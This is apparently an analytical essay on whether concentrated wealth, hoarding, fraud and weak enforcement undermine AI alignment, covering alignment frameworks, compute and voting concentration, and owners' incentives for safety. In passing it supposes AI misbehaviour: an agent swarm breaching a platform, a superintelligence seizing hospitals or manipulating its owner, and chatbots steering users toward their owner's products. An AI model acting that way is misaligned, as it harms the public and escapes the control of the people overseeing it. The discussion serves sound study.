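# Whether the concentration of wealth and power undermines the prospects for AI alignment

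## What does it mean to say that concentrated wealth and power could undermine AI alignment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. These goals may be modest, such as sorting job applications without racial bias, or very large, such as running a company's research for weeks with little supervision. Most of the work is technical, such as designing training methods, testing AI models for bad behaviour and trying to work out what happens inside them.

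Some writers believe that this technical work depends on the society around it. They think a society where a few people hold most of the wealth and power, and where hoarding, fraud and unenforced law are ordinary, will be worse at making AI do what people want. Others reply that alignment is an engineering problem, or that the owners of AI want obedient machines as much as anyone, or that a few rich developers will take more care than many struggling ones. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "what people want" can mean only what the owner wants or also what everyone else wants.

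### Whose goals?

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two senses of alignment. Direct alignment means that an AI system does what its operator wants, where the operator is the person or organisation that builds and runs it. Social alignment means that the system's behaviour also serves the other people it affects.

One of their examples shows that the kind of alignment failure can depend on what the developer wants rather than on the code. Mark, a developer, builds a recommendation system for a social network and sets it to maximise engagement. Political polarisation rises. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he gave the system too narrow a goal and it had a side effect he never wanted, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, Mark learns about the polarisation and carries on. The system is now doing exactly what he wants, so direct alignment has succeeded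 and social alignment has failed, even though the software and the harm are the same in both versions.

Economists call that harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. An AI system can impose externalities and still be socially aligned. For example, when a company's AI improves its product, a competitor loses customers, but Korinek and Balwit count the system as socially aligned if the company obeys the law and the competition benefits consumers. Social alignment also doesn't require everyone to agree. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, in general, no method short of dictatorship can combine individual preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for society. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking. An AI system violates social alignment when it picks an option that people generally agree is worse than another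 available one. Where people really disagree, the definition doesn't settle whether the system is socially aligned.

They trace social misalignment to two causes. Sometimes operators break existing norms, and sometimes the norm does not exist yet, as with mass surveillance. When spying took a great deal of labour, governments could watch only a few suspects, so a law against watching everybody would have been redundant. AI greatly reduced the labour required. Stricter courts help when operators break existing norms, but somebody has to write the missing ones, and who gets to write them depends on who already has power.

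Korinek and Balwit point out that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the social alignment problem simply by solving the direct one. But an altruist who is wrong about what society wants becomes a dictator, and Korinek and Balwit consider this a serious risk wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) adds ignorance as a second thing that can go wrong. It sorts misalignment along three axes: the objectives people give a system, the information they have about what it does, and the principals, meaning the people whose interests it serves. A system with a flawless objective can still fail because nobody can monitor its outputs, and a transparent, high-performing system can still serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a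 problem of governance rather than of engineering alone. The framework shows that engineering cannot settle whose interests count, but not how much of the remaining difficulty is engineering, which could be most of it for direct alignment.

### Concentration, hoarding, fraud and enforcement

Concentration means that a small number of people or organisations hold a large share of wealth, computing power or political influence. It differs from hoarding, which is the practice of keeping wealth, computing power or knowledge from others to preserve an advantage rather than to produce something with it.

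The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *Oppression and production are competing explanations for wealth inequality*, uses two workshops to illustrate the difference between hoarding resources and merely concentrating them. In the first, one person sits on a pile of wrenches while the others work with their bare hands. A visitor would infer a conflict and expect bad work. In the second, one person also has all the wrenches, but lends them out freely, knows which one fits which job and makes sure they come back. Ownership is equally concentrated in both shops, but the second may benefit from it. Similarly, a company that runs thousands of AI chips day and night has concentrated computing power without hoarding it, while a company that buys chips mainly to keep them from competitors is hoarding. So is a laboratory that finds a better safety test and keeps it secret to stay ahead, unless publishing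 it would be dangerous. The size of someone's holdings alone doesn't show whether they are hoarding, and as one of Hoffman's readers objected, some fortunes come from luck.

Fraud is deliberate deception for gain. Misreporting also includes honest error and selective disclosure, so a developer who publishes only its flattering safety results has misreported but has not necessarily committed fraud. Enforcement requires both detecting breaches of law and penalizing them. Inspectors may find a violation that no court will punish, or the penalties may be severe but nobody checks for violations.

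A country can have concentrated wealth without weak law enforcement, or the reverse, though people who worry about "oligarchy" tend to treat the two as one condition. In one country, a dozen billionaires might own most of the industry but still go to jail if they lie to investors. Another might have nearly equal incomes but courts so slow or so easy to bribe that cheating goes unpunished. The danger in the first country comes from what the law allows the rich to do and from the laws they lobby for. In the second, it comes from any developer, however small, that finds it can skip safety tests without penalty. A wealth tax would not fix the second country's problem, and more inspectors would help the first only a little.

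### The argument in three premises

With those terms fixed, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Institutions (companies, investors, courts, regulators, elections) settle who builds advanced AI, which conduct earns money and standing, and who can object with any effect.
2. Concentration, fraud and weak enforcement distort those decisions. Owners meet fewer objections, careless developers keep their profits, and investors and officials act on false reports.
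3. Distorted decisions lead to AI that developers build with less care, or that serves fewer people.

The last premise covers two different outcomes, which cannot both be true of a single system. In the first, AI will obey nobody. Direct alignment has then failed, and the billionaire who paid for the system is in the same trouble as everyone else. In the second, AI will obey only a few people, so direct alignment has worked and the problem is who gives the orders. A very rich owner who spends heavily on controlling an AI system can make the first outcome less likely and the second more likely. Anyone who cites concentration as a reason to expect AI to "go wrong" should therefore specify which outcome they mean.

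*Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, by the economist Kaushik Basu (2026), shows how easily the risk of AI that obeys nobody can be confused with the risk of AI that serves a powerful few. Basu opens with two examples of the first risk. One is a warning from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade exceeds 10%. The other is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by hundreds of AI agents acting as a swarm. A few paragraphs later, Basu calls it more realistic that a handful of the super-rich will use AI to set up a global authoritarian state, and proposes a special tax on their wealth. This tax responds to the second risk but is much less relevant to runaway agents, although Basu suggests that the revenue could help finance less dangerous technologies.

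Others treat technical alignment and the question of who controls AI as separate problems, and worry about both. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a forum post, starts from the suspicion that power tends to go to people willing to trample others. It argues that knowing how to point an AI at a good future is not enough, because someone must also make sure that the people in charge point it there. According to the post, a technical solution without that assurance is worse than holding back.

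### Who makes the argument

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest academic treatment of the institutional side. It points out that an AI system can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if the operating organisation's goals conflict with other people's. It calls for designers to align AI systems and institutions together, which is what "full stack" refers to.

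They give three reasons why institutions drift away from what people value. First, incentives at one level distort values at the next. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily active users, advertisers buy impressions, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Second, shared goals become hard to voice. Once political pressure focuses attention on test scores, parents and voters argue about how to raise them, and the debate leaves out the wish for creative or well-rounded citizens. Third, correction is slow, because elections and regulation take years or decades while the technology keeps changing.

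This is good evidence that institutions shape AI, but very little of it concerns inequality. If everyone in a country owned equal shares in its companies, those companies would still have quarterly revenue, and platforms funded by advertising would still count clicks. Edelman and colleagues come closest to discussing concentration when they write about the documents some developers now use to steer their models, which list the values a model should follow. They warn that loosely worded documents of this kind are open to lobbying and to the values of "anyone with cultural power or political capital". This is a concrete way for power to affect a model's behaviour, and outsiders could check for it if developers published successive drafts and said who had asked for the changes.

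They propose "thick models of value", which record why someone holds a value and how it connects with other values, so that a system could tell a wish for friendship from a habit of compulsive scrolling. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical. It also doesn't give a platform that earns more from scrolling a reason to adopt the better model.

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) thinks society would very likely have contained the damage from AI had it arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s. Incomes were far more equal then, taxes were steeply progressive and antitrust policy was robust. Instead, AI is arriving in a country where wealth is more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, and where the state barely enforces worker protections or antitrust law. Krugman regards the concentration as both a cause and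 an effect of such policies. The one way out he suggests is that the impact of AI might itself provoke a backlash against the oligarchs.

A later essay, *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, adds a feedback loop. Krugman argues that spending on data centres is crowding out housing and manufacturing, where the same money would employ many more people. Wages then grow more slowly and income shifts towards owners of capital. Ownership of capital is very unequal, so this shift strengthens the small group at the top.

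The comparison with the 1950s has two weaknesses as evidence about alignment. First, inequality, taxation and regulation all differ between the two periods, so the comparison cannot show which of them would have contained the damage. Perhaps strong regulators would have been enough, even in a country with many millionaires. Second, Krugman is concerned with social, political and economic damage. Extending his argument to alignment requires evidence that weak antitrust enforcement or low taxes on capital change how carefully a company trains and tests a model.

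A third version predates both and is closer to the language of hoarding and fraud. *The 'Bad Parent' Problem* (Beyond Singularity, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens humanity to a parent who preaches one thing and does another. It argues that people praise honesty but admire success won by deceit, and that they proclaim humane values but put profit and the accumulation of resources first. An AI system learns from data about what people do as well as from instructions, so it may pick up the strategies that visibly work. The post concludes that reliable alignment might be impossible unless society aligns itself first.

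That mechanism works through the training data rather than through institutions, so it is a weaker argument about the present distribution of wealth than it appears. Developers train models on text from many countries and several centuries, and a sharp fall in American inequality next year would hardly change that text. The text also contains a great deal of condemnation of swindlers, along with accounts of their swindles. A model can learn to describe how fraud pays without becoming disposed to commit it, and experiments are needed to test whether it does become so disposed. The idea that rewards shape a model is more promising, but the relevant rewards are those set during training, which the companies developing the models control.

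### If society cannot align its corporations

A popular shortcut skips the premises and argues that corporations are powerful artificial agents, that society has failed to make them serve the public, and that it will therefore fail with AI too. The blog essay *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* makes the argument about that bluntly, and treats the corporate record as an ongoing demonstration that people cannot solve alignment problems.

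The publisher Tim O'Reilly makes the most careful case in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023). He borrows the novelist Charlie Stross's idea that corporations are "slow AIs", and compares them with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI told to make paperclips ends up monopolising the world's resources. The corporation's overriding command is to increase profit and shareholder value. Human executives and boards are nominally in charge, but companies pay them in stock options, which reward them for pursuing the same goal. O'Reilly's main example is Purdue Pharma, whose managers lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings for the opioid OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive. Purdue was eventually penalised, but only after most of the damage had happened.

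The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers noted in lecture slides that a corporation gathers information, has goals, makes plans and acts on them, and so meets a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent. It is also artificial, because the state creates it by a legal agreement. But Kuipers also insisted that corporations consist of people, and this is the basis of the first serious objection to comparing them with AI systems. An executive who orders something monstrous needs the cooperation of accountants, engineers and drivers, who have consciences, fear prison and talk to journalists. Nothing guarantees that an AI system contains any equivalent of these people.

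Corporations are also less capable than the superintelligent machines they are compared to. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says they are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel, and that on other tasks they do no better than a very able human. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, the AI safety educator Robert Miles accepts that SpaceX designs better rockets than any single engineer could, but notes that a calculator is also superhuman at arithmetic without being a superintelligence.

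These differences make the analogy a poor one, but they aren't very reassuring. If corporations are slower and more humane than a superintelligent AI would be, and people still cannot control them, the prospects for controlling AI look worse.

The more damaging reply is that people control their institutions rather well, considering how much power those institutions hold. The US Federal Reserve is mandated to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and it has enough power to wreck the economy. Its officials pursue that mandate, more or less, within legal limits. An AI system with the same powers and an equally good record would count as a major success for alignment. Comparing the Federal Reserve with today's chatbots is not useful, because chatbots have much less power to misuse.

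The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) reverses the comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, using the record of corporations as a reason to doubt that powerful agents with imperfect goals bring catastrophe. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, so their record is the one that should count. That seems right, and it makes the record considerably worse.

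*Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* argues that corporations once had a public purpose and lost it to shareholder value. When its author brought the argument to LessWrong, in *My take on AI alignment corporate misalignment and DAOs*, a reader answered that early corporations had treated colonial subjects so badly that they were, if anything, less aligned with humanity than modern AI companies. The author conceded the point. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Multinational corporations as optimizers*, claimed that China under Mao, with no shareholders to please, did more environmental damage than the West. In the commenter's view, firms and governments serve the public only under carefully designed rules.

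Developers can copy an AI model, run it through thousands of test situations, look inside it and adjust it by further training, but nobody can do this with a company such as Purdue Pharma. Failure to align companies is therefore weak evidence about whether the technical problem of aligning AI can be solved.

The analogy does help explain where control comes from when it works. Lacker (2023), in *On the impossibility of AI alignment*, observes that Nike pursues profit far more than any particular human value. People can still live with such companies because a customer who dislikes Nike can buy from Adidas, which shifts money and power to Adidas, even though both companies know far more about shoes than any customer. This stops working under a monopoly. The Federal Reserve, likewise, answers to laws and elected politicians. So the best reply to the corporate analogy supports the premise that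 institutions matter, but leaves open whether concentration is weakening them.

O'Reilly also argues, without relying on an analogy, that AI systems will inherit corporate objectives because corporations create, own and manage them. Researchers can test this causal claim. If it is true, we should expect AI to serve shareholders faithfully, which is not by itself a reason to expect AI to escape their control.

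### The evidence each premise needs

The premise that institutions shape AI is the easiest to believe. It would gain support if developers with similar technology but different owners, legal duties or competitors spent different amounts on safety or released their models at a different pace. If they all behaved alike, institutions would seem to matter little, and the engineers who call alignment a technical problem would have a stronger case.

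The premise about distortion has three parts, concentration, fraud and enforcement, and each needs its own evidence. Concentration requires figures on who controls the chips, the money and the leading models, and records of who lobbied for which rule and got it. Fraud requires cases where a developer's safety statements turned out to be false, and some estimate of how many such cases stay hidden. Enforcement requires signs that developers change their conduct when penalties become likely. Older industries with long accident and court records can fill some of the gaps if the comparison varies one condition at a time. Krugman's example of the 1950s varies several at once.

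The last premise needs evidence linking it to the behaviour of actual AI systems. To support the conclusion that AI will obey nobody, researchers need to show that hurried or underfunded safety work leads to models that ignore their operators. They also need to answer two objections: that owners, who would suffer too, will fund enough safety work out of self-interest, and that a race among many small developers might be worse than the dominance of a few. To support the conclusion that AI will obey only a few, researchers need cases where a model does what its developer wants at the expense of users or the public. Such cases are not also evidence of disobedience, because a chatbot that steers customers towards its owner's products is bad for the customers but is also a sign that the owner can control it.

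## How concentrated is control over advanced AI today?

Five American companies run the best-equipped AI laboratories: OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. How concentrated control is depends on what one measures, so models, chips, voting power in companies and household wealth need separate figures. Anthropic, for example, builds some of the most capable models but owns very few of the chips they run on. Amazon owns a great many chips, but its own laboratory is well behind.

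### The best models and those close behind

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data for May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. From January to May, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

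Estimates of that lag vary with the date and the skill. The newsletter Interconnects judged that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was only as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

Scores like these are imprecise. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 overlap, and the gap between any two models could be much smaller or larger than it looks. The index also covers few models that companies haven't released, so it probably understates the leaders' advantage. It doesn't measure what companies earn from AI, where the gap is far wider. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

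### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Ownership of computing power is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

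The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into China by the end of 2025. Those smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total and raise its share of the world's computing power to about 8 to 10%.

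Chip ownership does not measure how much computing power each AI laboratory uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and Google and Meta use many of theirs for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each laboratory was using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

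Those figures add up to about 6 million. The world's data centres were then running perhaps 12 to 16 million, so the five laboratories probably used less than half of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommender systems and scientific work. But the leaders' share is growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's total tripled, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster.

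The five laboratories are also less independent of one another than they look. Google competes with Anthropic, rents chips to it and owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX, also a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing power over three years, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Such a supplier has some power over a laboratory even if it never interferes with the laboratory's models, because the laboratory cannot easily switch suppliers when chips are scarce.

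### Votes, fortunes and wages

Investors now value three of these businesses at more than a trillion dollars each. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares promised but not yet issued. It passed $2 trillion when trading opened, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX, which also makes rockets and satellites, listed in June at about $1.77 trillion. OpenAI is still private, and NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reports that the company had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion before AI shares fell.

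Votes are a better guide than valuations to who can give orders, because a valuation depends on expected profits and can move by hundreds of billions of dollars in a month without changing who controls the chips. Outsiders can own most of a leading AI company and still be unable to outvote the people who run it. Musk has about 85% of the votes at SpaceX, and Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* notes that the founders of Google and Facebook also gave themselves extra votes before listing. At Anthropic, a single share held for the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, although each owns only about 3.2% of the ordinary stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors.

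Voting shares don't measure informal power. Founders with a majority of votes still need engineers to stay, suppliers to deliver chips and governments to let them operate.

Household wealth is much less concentrated than votes. The Federal Reserve has for some years estimated that the richest 1% of American households hold around 30% of household wealth, up from about 23% in 1989. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* puts the combined fortunes of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion, though SpaceX's listing has probably pushed the total higher. AI is also creating new large fortunes. Each Anthropic founder, for example, kept shares and options worth about $20 billion at the offer price. But most people in the top 1% have no say over any AI system, so a national wealth share is a poor measure of who controls AI, though a more useful one of who could pay for lobbying.

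In the US national accounts, pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, down from nearly three-fifths around 1970. Most of that fall came before the AI boom, so it is weak evidence for Krugman's argument that spending on data centres shifts income towards owners of capital. The measure also leaves out most of what the self-employed earn, and it counts the salaries of star AI researchers and cleaners alike as labour income.

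### Why there are so few producers

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. The main reason is that a model costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to run. For example, if a model cost $10 billion to build and $50 per customer to run, a company with 500 million customers would spend an average of $70 on each, while one with 20 million would spend $550 and could not match its rival's price.

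With small changes, the same model can also do many jobs, such as planning holidays and checking computer code, so a single company can serve dozens of industries without paying to train a separate model for each. Vipra and Korinek call these savings economies of scope and expect them to be very large. They think network effects, where a product improves because more people use it, are minor so far, although developers learn from their users' conversations.

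The inputs needed to build advanced AI are also scarce. Big technology companies hold most of the data people generate online. Experienced researchers take years to train, so a newcomer has to pay a lot to hire them away from the leaders. Chips are expensive and come from a supply chain with several bottlenecks. The leaders also now keep secret how they build their latest models, whereas in 2018 a newcomer could read how such models were built.

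Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that the cost of computing power was not yet high enough to keep entrants out for long, but that it would become a serious barrier with larger models. It has since become one. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

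They also expected intense competition behind a few market leaders, which fairly describes the industry today. The tendency towards a single company has been weaker than the theory suggests, likely in part because running the models is expensive too. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers rather than to develop models, and the amount needed to serve customers grows with their number. In the formula, c is large, which reduces the advantage of a larger n.

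### What spreads control

OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023, but the lead has changed often since then. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index in late October, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still ahead in coding. When Kimi K3 came out earlier in the year, Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max held the top two places, according to Interconnects. Customers who dislike one of these companies can switch to another of about the same quality, which disciplines the companies much as Lacker saw in the market for shoes.

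Open-weight models spread control further, because no company can switch off a copy that someone else is running. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that three Chinese models, from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, were comparable in intelligence to the leading closed models at a sixth to a half of the price. Smaller open models spread control further still, because they can run on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models of this size matched the frontier's performance within a year.

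How much a four-month lag behind the best models matters depends on the use. For a hospital summarising patient notes, a model that far behind is nearly as good and much cheaper. For a government defending its networks against the newest hacking tools, four months could be decisive. Open weights also don't spread ownership of the chips. A university can download Kimi for free, but it must still rent machines to run it at any scale, quite possibly from one of the five companies that own most of them. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even as the price of a given level of ability fell.

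### Is anyone hoarding?

The obvious candidates for AI's version of Hoffman's pile of wrenches are chips bought ahead of need and strong models kept inside the company.

Purchases of computing power are far ahead of present use. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and only $70 billion of that falls due within a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had also sold several million H100-equivalents that were probably not yet running.

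Neither fact is good evidence of hoarding. Epoch AI attributes the idle chips to the weeks or months it takes to install them. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. SpaceX has also rented an entire data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which a hoarder would not do. An owner refusing to rent out idle chips at the market price would be much stronger evidence.

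Long contracts can have the same effect as hoarding, even when the buyers are not trying to keep chips from competitors. If two or three companies reserve most of the chips that factories will make over the next few years, a newcomer cannot buy them.

Withheld models are harder to judge, because withholding can serve both safety and competitive advantage. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and design in 2023, it cited both "the competitive landscape" and "safety concerns". After ChatGPT came out, Google began holding back its research papers until it had turned the results into products, which looks more clearly like withholding for advantage. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public.

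The most disputed case is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer this model to the public because the model was so much better at hacking. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

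A sceptic can argue that Anthropic limited access to the model to gain an advantage and used caution as a pretext. Anthropic alone chose who got the model, the chosen organisations had a head start on everyone else, and warning that a product is too powerful to sell is also excellent advertising.

The timing, however, favours the safety explanation, because a company protecting a commercial advantage would have little reason to sell a similar model to everyone two months later. The company also added safeguards against the danger it had named. Later events suggested that the danger was real. By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who had used the intervening months to repair their software were better off.

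Withholding a model concentrates power whether the developer does it for safety or for advantage. For two months, Anthropic decided who else could use a model that was unusually good at hacking, while it could still use the model itself. Outsiders could tell the two motives apart more easily if developers said in advance what would end a restriction and let someone independent check the danger.

The table sets the different kinds of control side by side.

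| Kind of power | How concentrated | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Building the most capable models | High: a handful of US companies, with open-weight models some months behind | Lead changes often; no clear trend in the gap |
| Owning AI chips | High: five US companies hold 71% | Rising, from 63% in early 2024 |
| Using AI chips | Moderate: five laboratories probably use under half | Rising, led by OpenAI and Anthropic |
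| Voting control of AI companies | Very high at SpaceX and Anthropic | Entrenched by special shares |
| Access to unreleased models | Very high: each developer decides | Unclear, since outsiders see little |
| US household wealth | Moderate: the top 1% hold around 30% | Up since 1989 |
| US income | Labour receives roughly half | Labour's share is down since 1970 |

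## Do the people who control AI have reason enough to pay for alignment?

One objection to blaming the rich for the dangers of AI is that its owners don't want it to go wrong either. They want AI that obeys them, and if a very capable system stopped obeying and killed people on a large scale, they would die with everyone else. On this view, AI that obeys nobody would result from the difficulty of the technical problem rather than from ill will, and replacing greedy owners with kind ones would not make that problem easier.

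Aligning a superintelligent system with even one person is hard. Suppose an owner with a failing heart orders the system to find a cure as fast as possible. If it follows her words literally, it might seize hospitals and experiment on thousands of patients. To follow her intentions, it has to know which risks she would accept, which laws she would break and how she weighs a month of her own life against other people's lives. She has never thought about most of these questions, and her answers would change with her mood. She might give an order while drunk that she would regret in the morning. A clever enough system could talk her into wanting whatever is easiest to deliver. An AI that handled these problems well would need nearly everything it would need to serve humanity as a whole. So people who fear a billionaire ruling the world through a superintelligence are assuming that somebody has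 solved most of alignment.

This is a good argument about motives, but technical difficulty and bad incentives can both be to blame. No airline wants its planes to crash, yet airlines differ in how much they spend on maintenance. If alignment were easy, even a careless company would manage it. Because it is hard, more depends on how much developers spend, how long they will wait and whether they admit that a test went badly, all of which are affected by incentives. If alignment is so hard that no budget would solve it in time, the only decision that matters is whether to build the system at all, and the owners' incentives affect that too.

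Waiting is the clearest case of a safety measure that an AI company has too little reason to take alone. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The following month, Anthropic published the filing required before a company sells shares to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that its core business plan is to use AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic won't wait alone partly because it has rivals, and partly because most of the benefit of waiting would go to people who don't own Anthropic.

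### How much of the harm does an owner count?

In a hypothetical case, a developer can release a model now or spend another year on safety. Releasing it now earns the developer an extra $50 billion but adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $200 billion, four times the developer's gain.

An owner who would bear 5% of the losses counts only $10 billion of expected harm, and releases the model. An owner who would bear 30% counts $60 billion, and waits. In general, if G is the gain, p the added chance of the accident, L the loss and s the owner's share of it, the owner goes ahead whenever

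G > s × p × L

With these numbers the owner changes course at a share of 25%, because a quarter of $200 billion is exactly $50 billion.

An owner's share of the losses also affects how much safety research they buy. An owner who bears 5% of losses stops paying once another dollar of research prevents less than $20 of expected harm, since 5% of $20 is $1. One who bears 30% keeps paying until another dollar prevents less than about $3.33 of harm, and someone who cared equally about everyone would keep paying until it prevented less than $1.

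So an owner with no malice can ignore most of the harm. But the example is also a problem for critics of concentration, because the owner with the larger stake is more careful. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next gang would take whatever he left. A bandit who settles down and taxes the same villages every year does better by leaving people enough to go on producing. He will also pay for roads and order, because he gets a share of the extra output. Olson called this kind of stake an "encompassing interest". By the same logic, someone who owned a third of the economy would have good reason to worry about AI accidents anywhere in it.

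A large stake makes people careful, but Olson did not conclude that autocrats make the best rulers. An autocrat who expects to lose power soon will go back to grabbing what he can, and an AI developer that expects a competitor to overtake it soon may behave similarly. Olson also thought that a democratic majority has a more encompassing interest than an autocrat, because its members earn wages and profits from the economy as well as controlling the taxes. A large voting public likewise has a bigger stake than any billionaire.

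The 30% owner is also hard to find in practice. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than their investment in a company. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so its shareholders could lose at most 5.5% of $20 trillion through their shares. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than it could insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Victims would bear the losses that shareholders and insurers did not cover. The American government, which collects roughly a quarter of national income in taxes, has a much more encompassing interest than any AI company. So does a pension fund that owns shares in every large business, but pension funds cannot outvote the founders of Anthropic or SpaceX.

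These calculations leave out the owner's own death. A founder whose whole fortune is a $20 billion stake in a $1.1 trillion company owns about 1.8% of it, which is roughly the position of each Anthropic founder. Her share of the $50 billion gain is $0.9 billion, which makes her 4.5% richer. If the accident would kill her, she has accepted a 1% chance of dying to get it. Most people with $20 billion would surely refuse, since the extra money would hardly change their lives. Great wealth could therefore make an owner more cautious about extinction.

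That motive weakens if she thinks the risk is tiny, that a competitor will take it anyway, or that AI will soon cure the disease she expects to die of. Founders of AI companies are also more likely than most people to think the risk is manageable, because those who think otherwise tend not to start AI companies.

The example also leaves out the benefit to customers. If early release were worth another $200 billion to them, for instance through better medicine, waiting would cost society $250 billion to avoid an expected loss of $200 billion. An owner with a 30% share of the losses would still wait, even though releasing would be better for society overall. Private incentives can therefore make an owner too cautious, although an owner who bears very little of the loss will usually not be cautious enough.

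### Power and the people who can say no

Most of us behave reasonably well partly to avoid financial losses and partly because we depend on others who have about as much power as we do. A manager who ignores a safety engineer may lose the engineer, then some customers and eventually the job. Great power removes much of this dependence. An owner whom nobody can dismiss and who chooses every colleague can go for years without hearing a serious objection. Such positions also attract people who want power for its own sake.

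A large stake helps alignment only if the owner judges the risk correctly. Suppose the owner who bears 30% of losses believes that the chance of an accident is 0.1% when it is really 1%. She estimates the expected harm at $6 billion instead of $60 billion, and releases the model. Concentration may give an owner more reason for caution while removing the people who would correct her mistakes. Several developers of similar power could still correct some of one another's mistakes, although they could also collude.

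The argument is based more on ordinary experience than on measurements of AI companies. It also assumes that the people around an owner want more caution than the owner does. Colleagues with valuable shares may want less, as in 2023, when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman.

### What developers spend on safety

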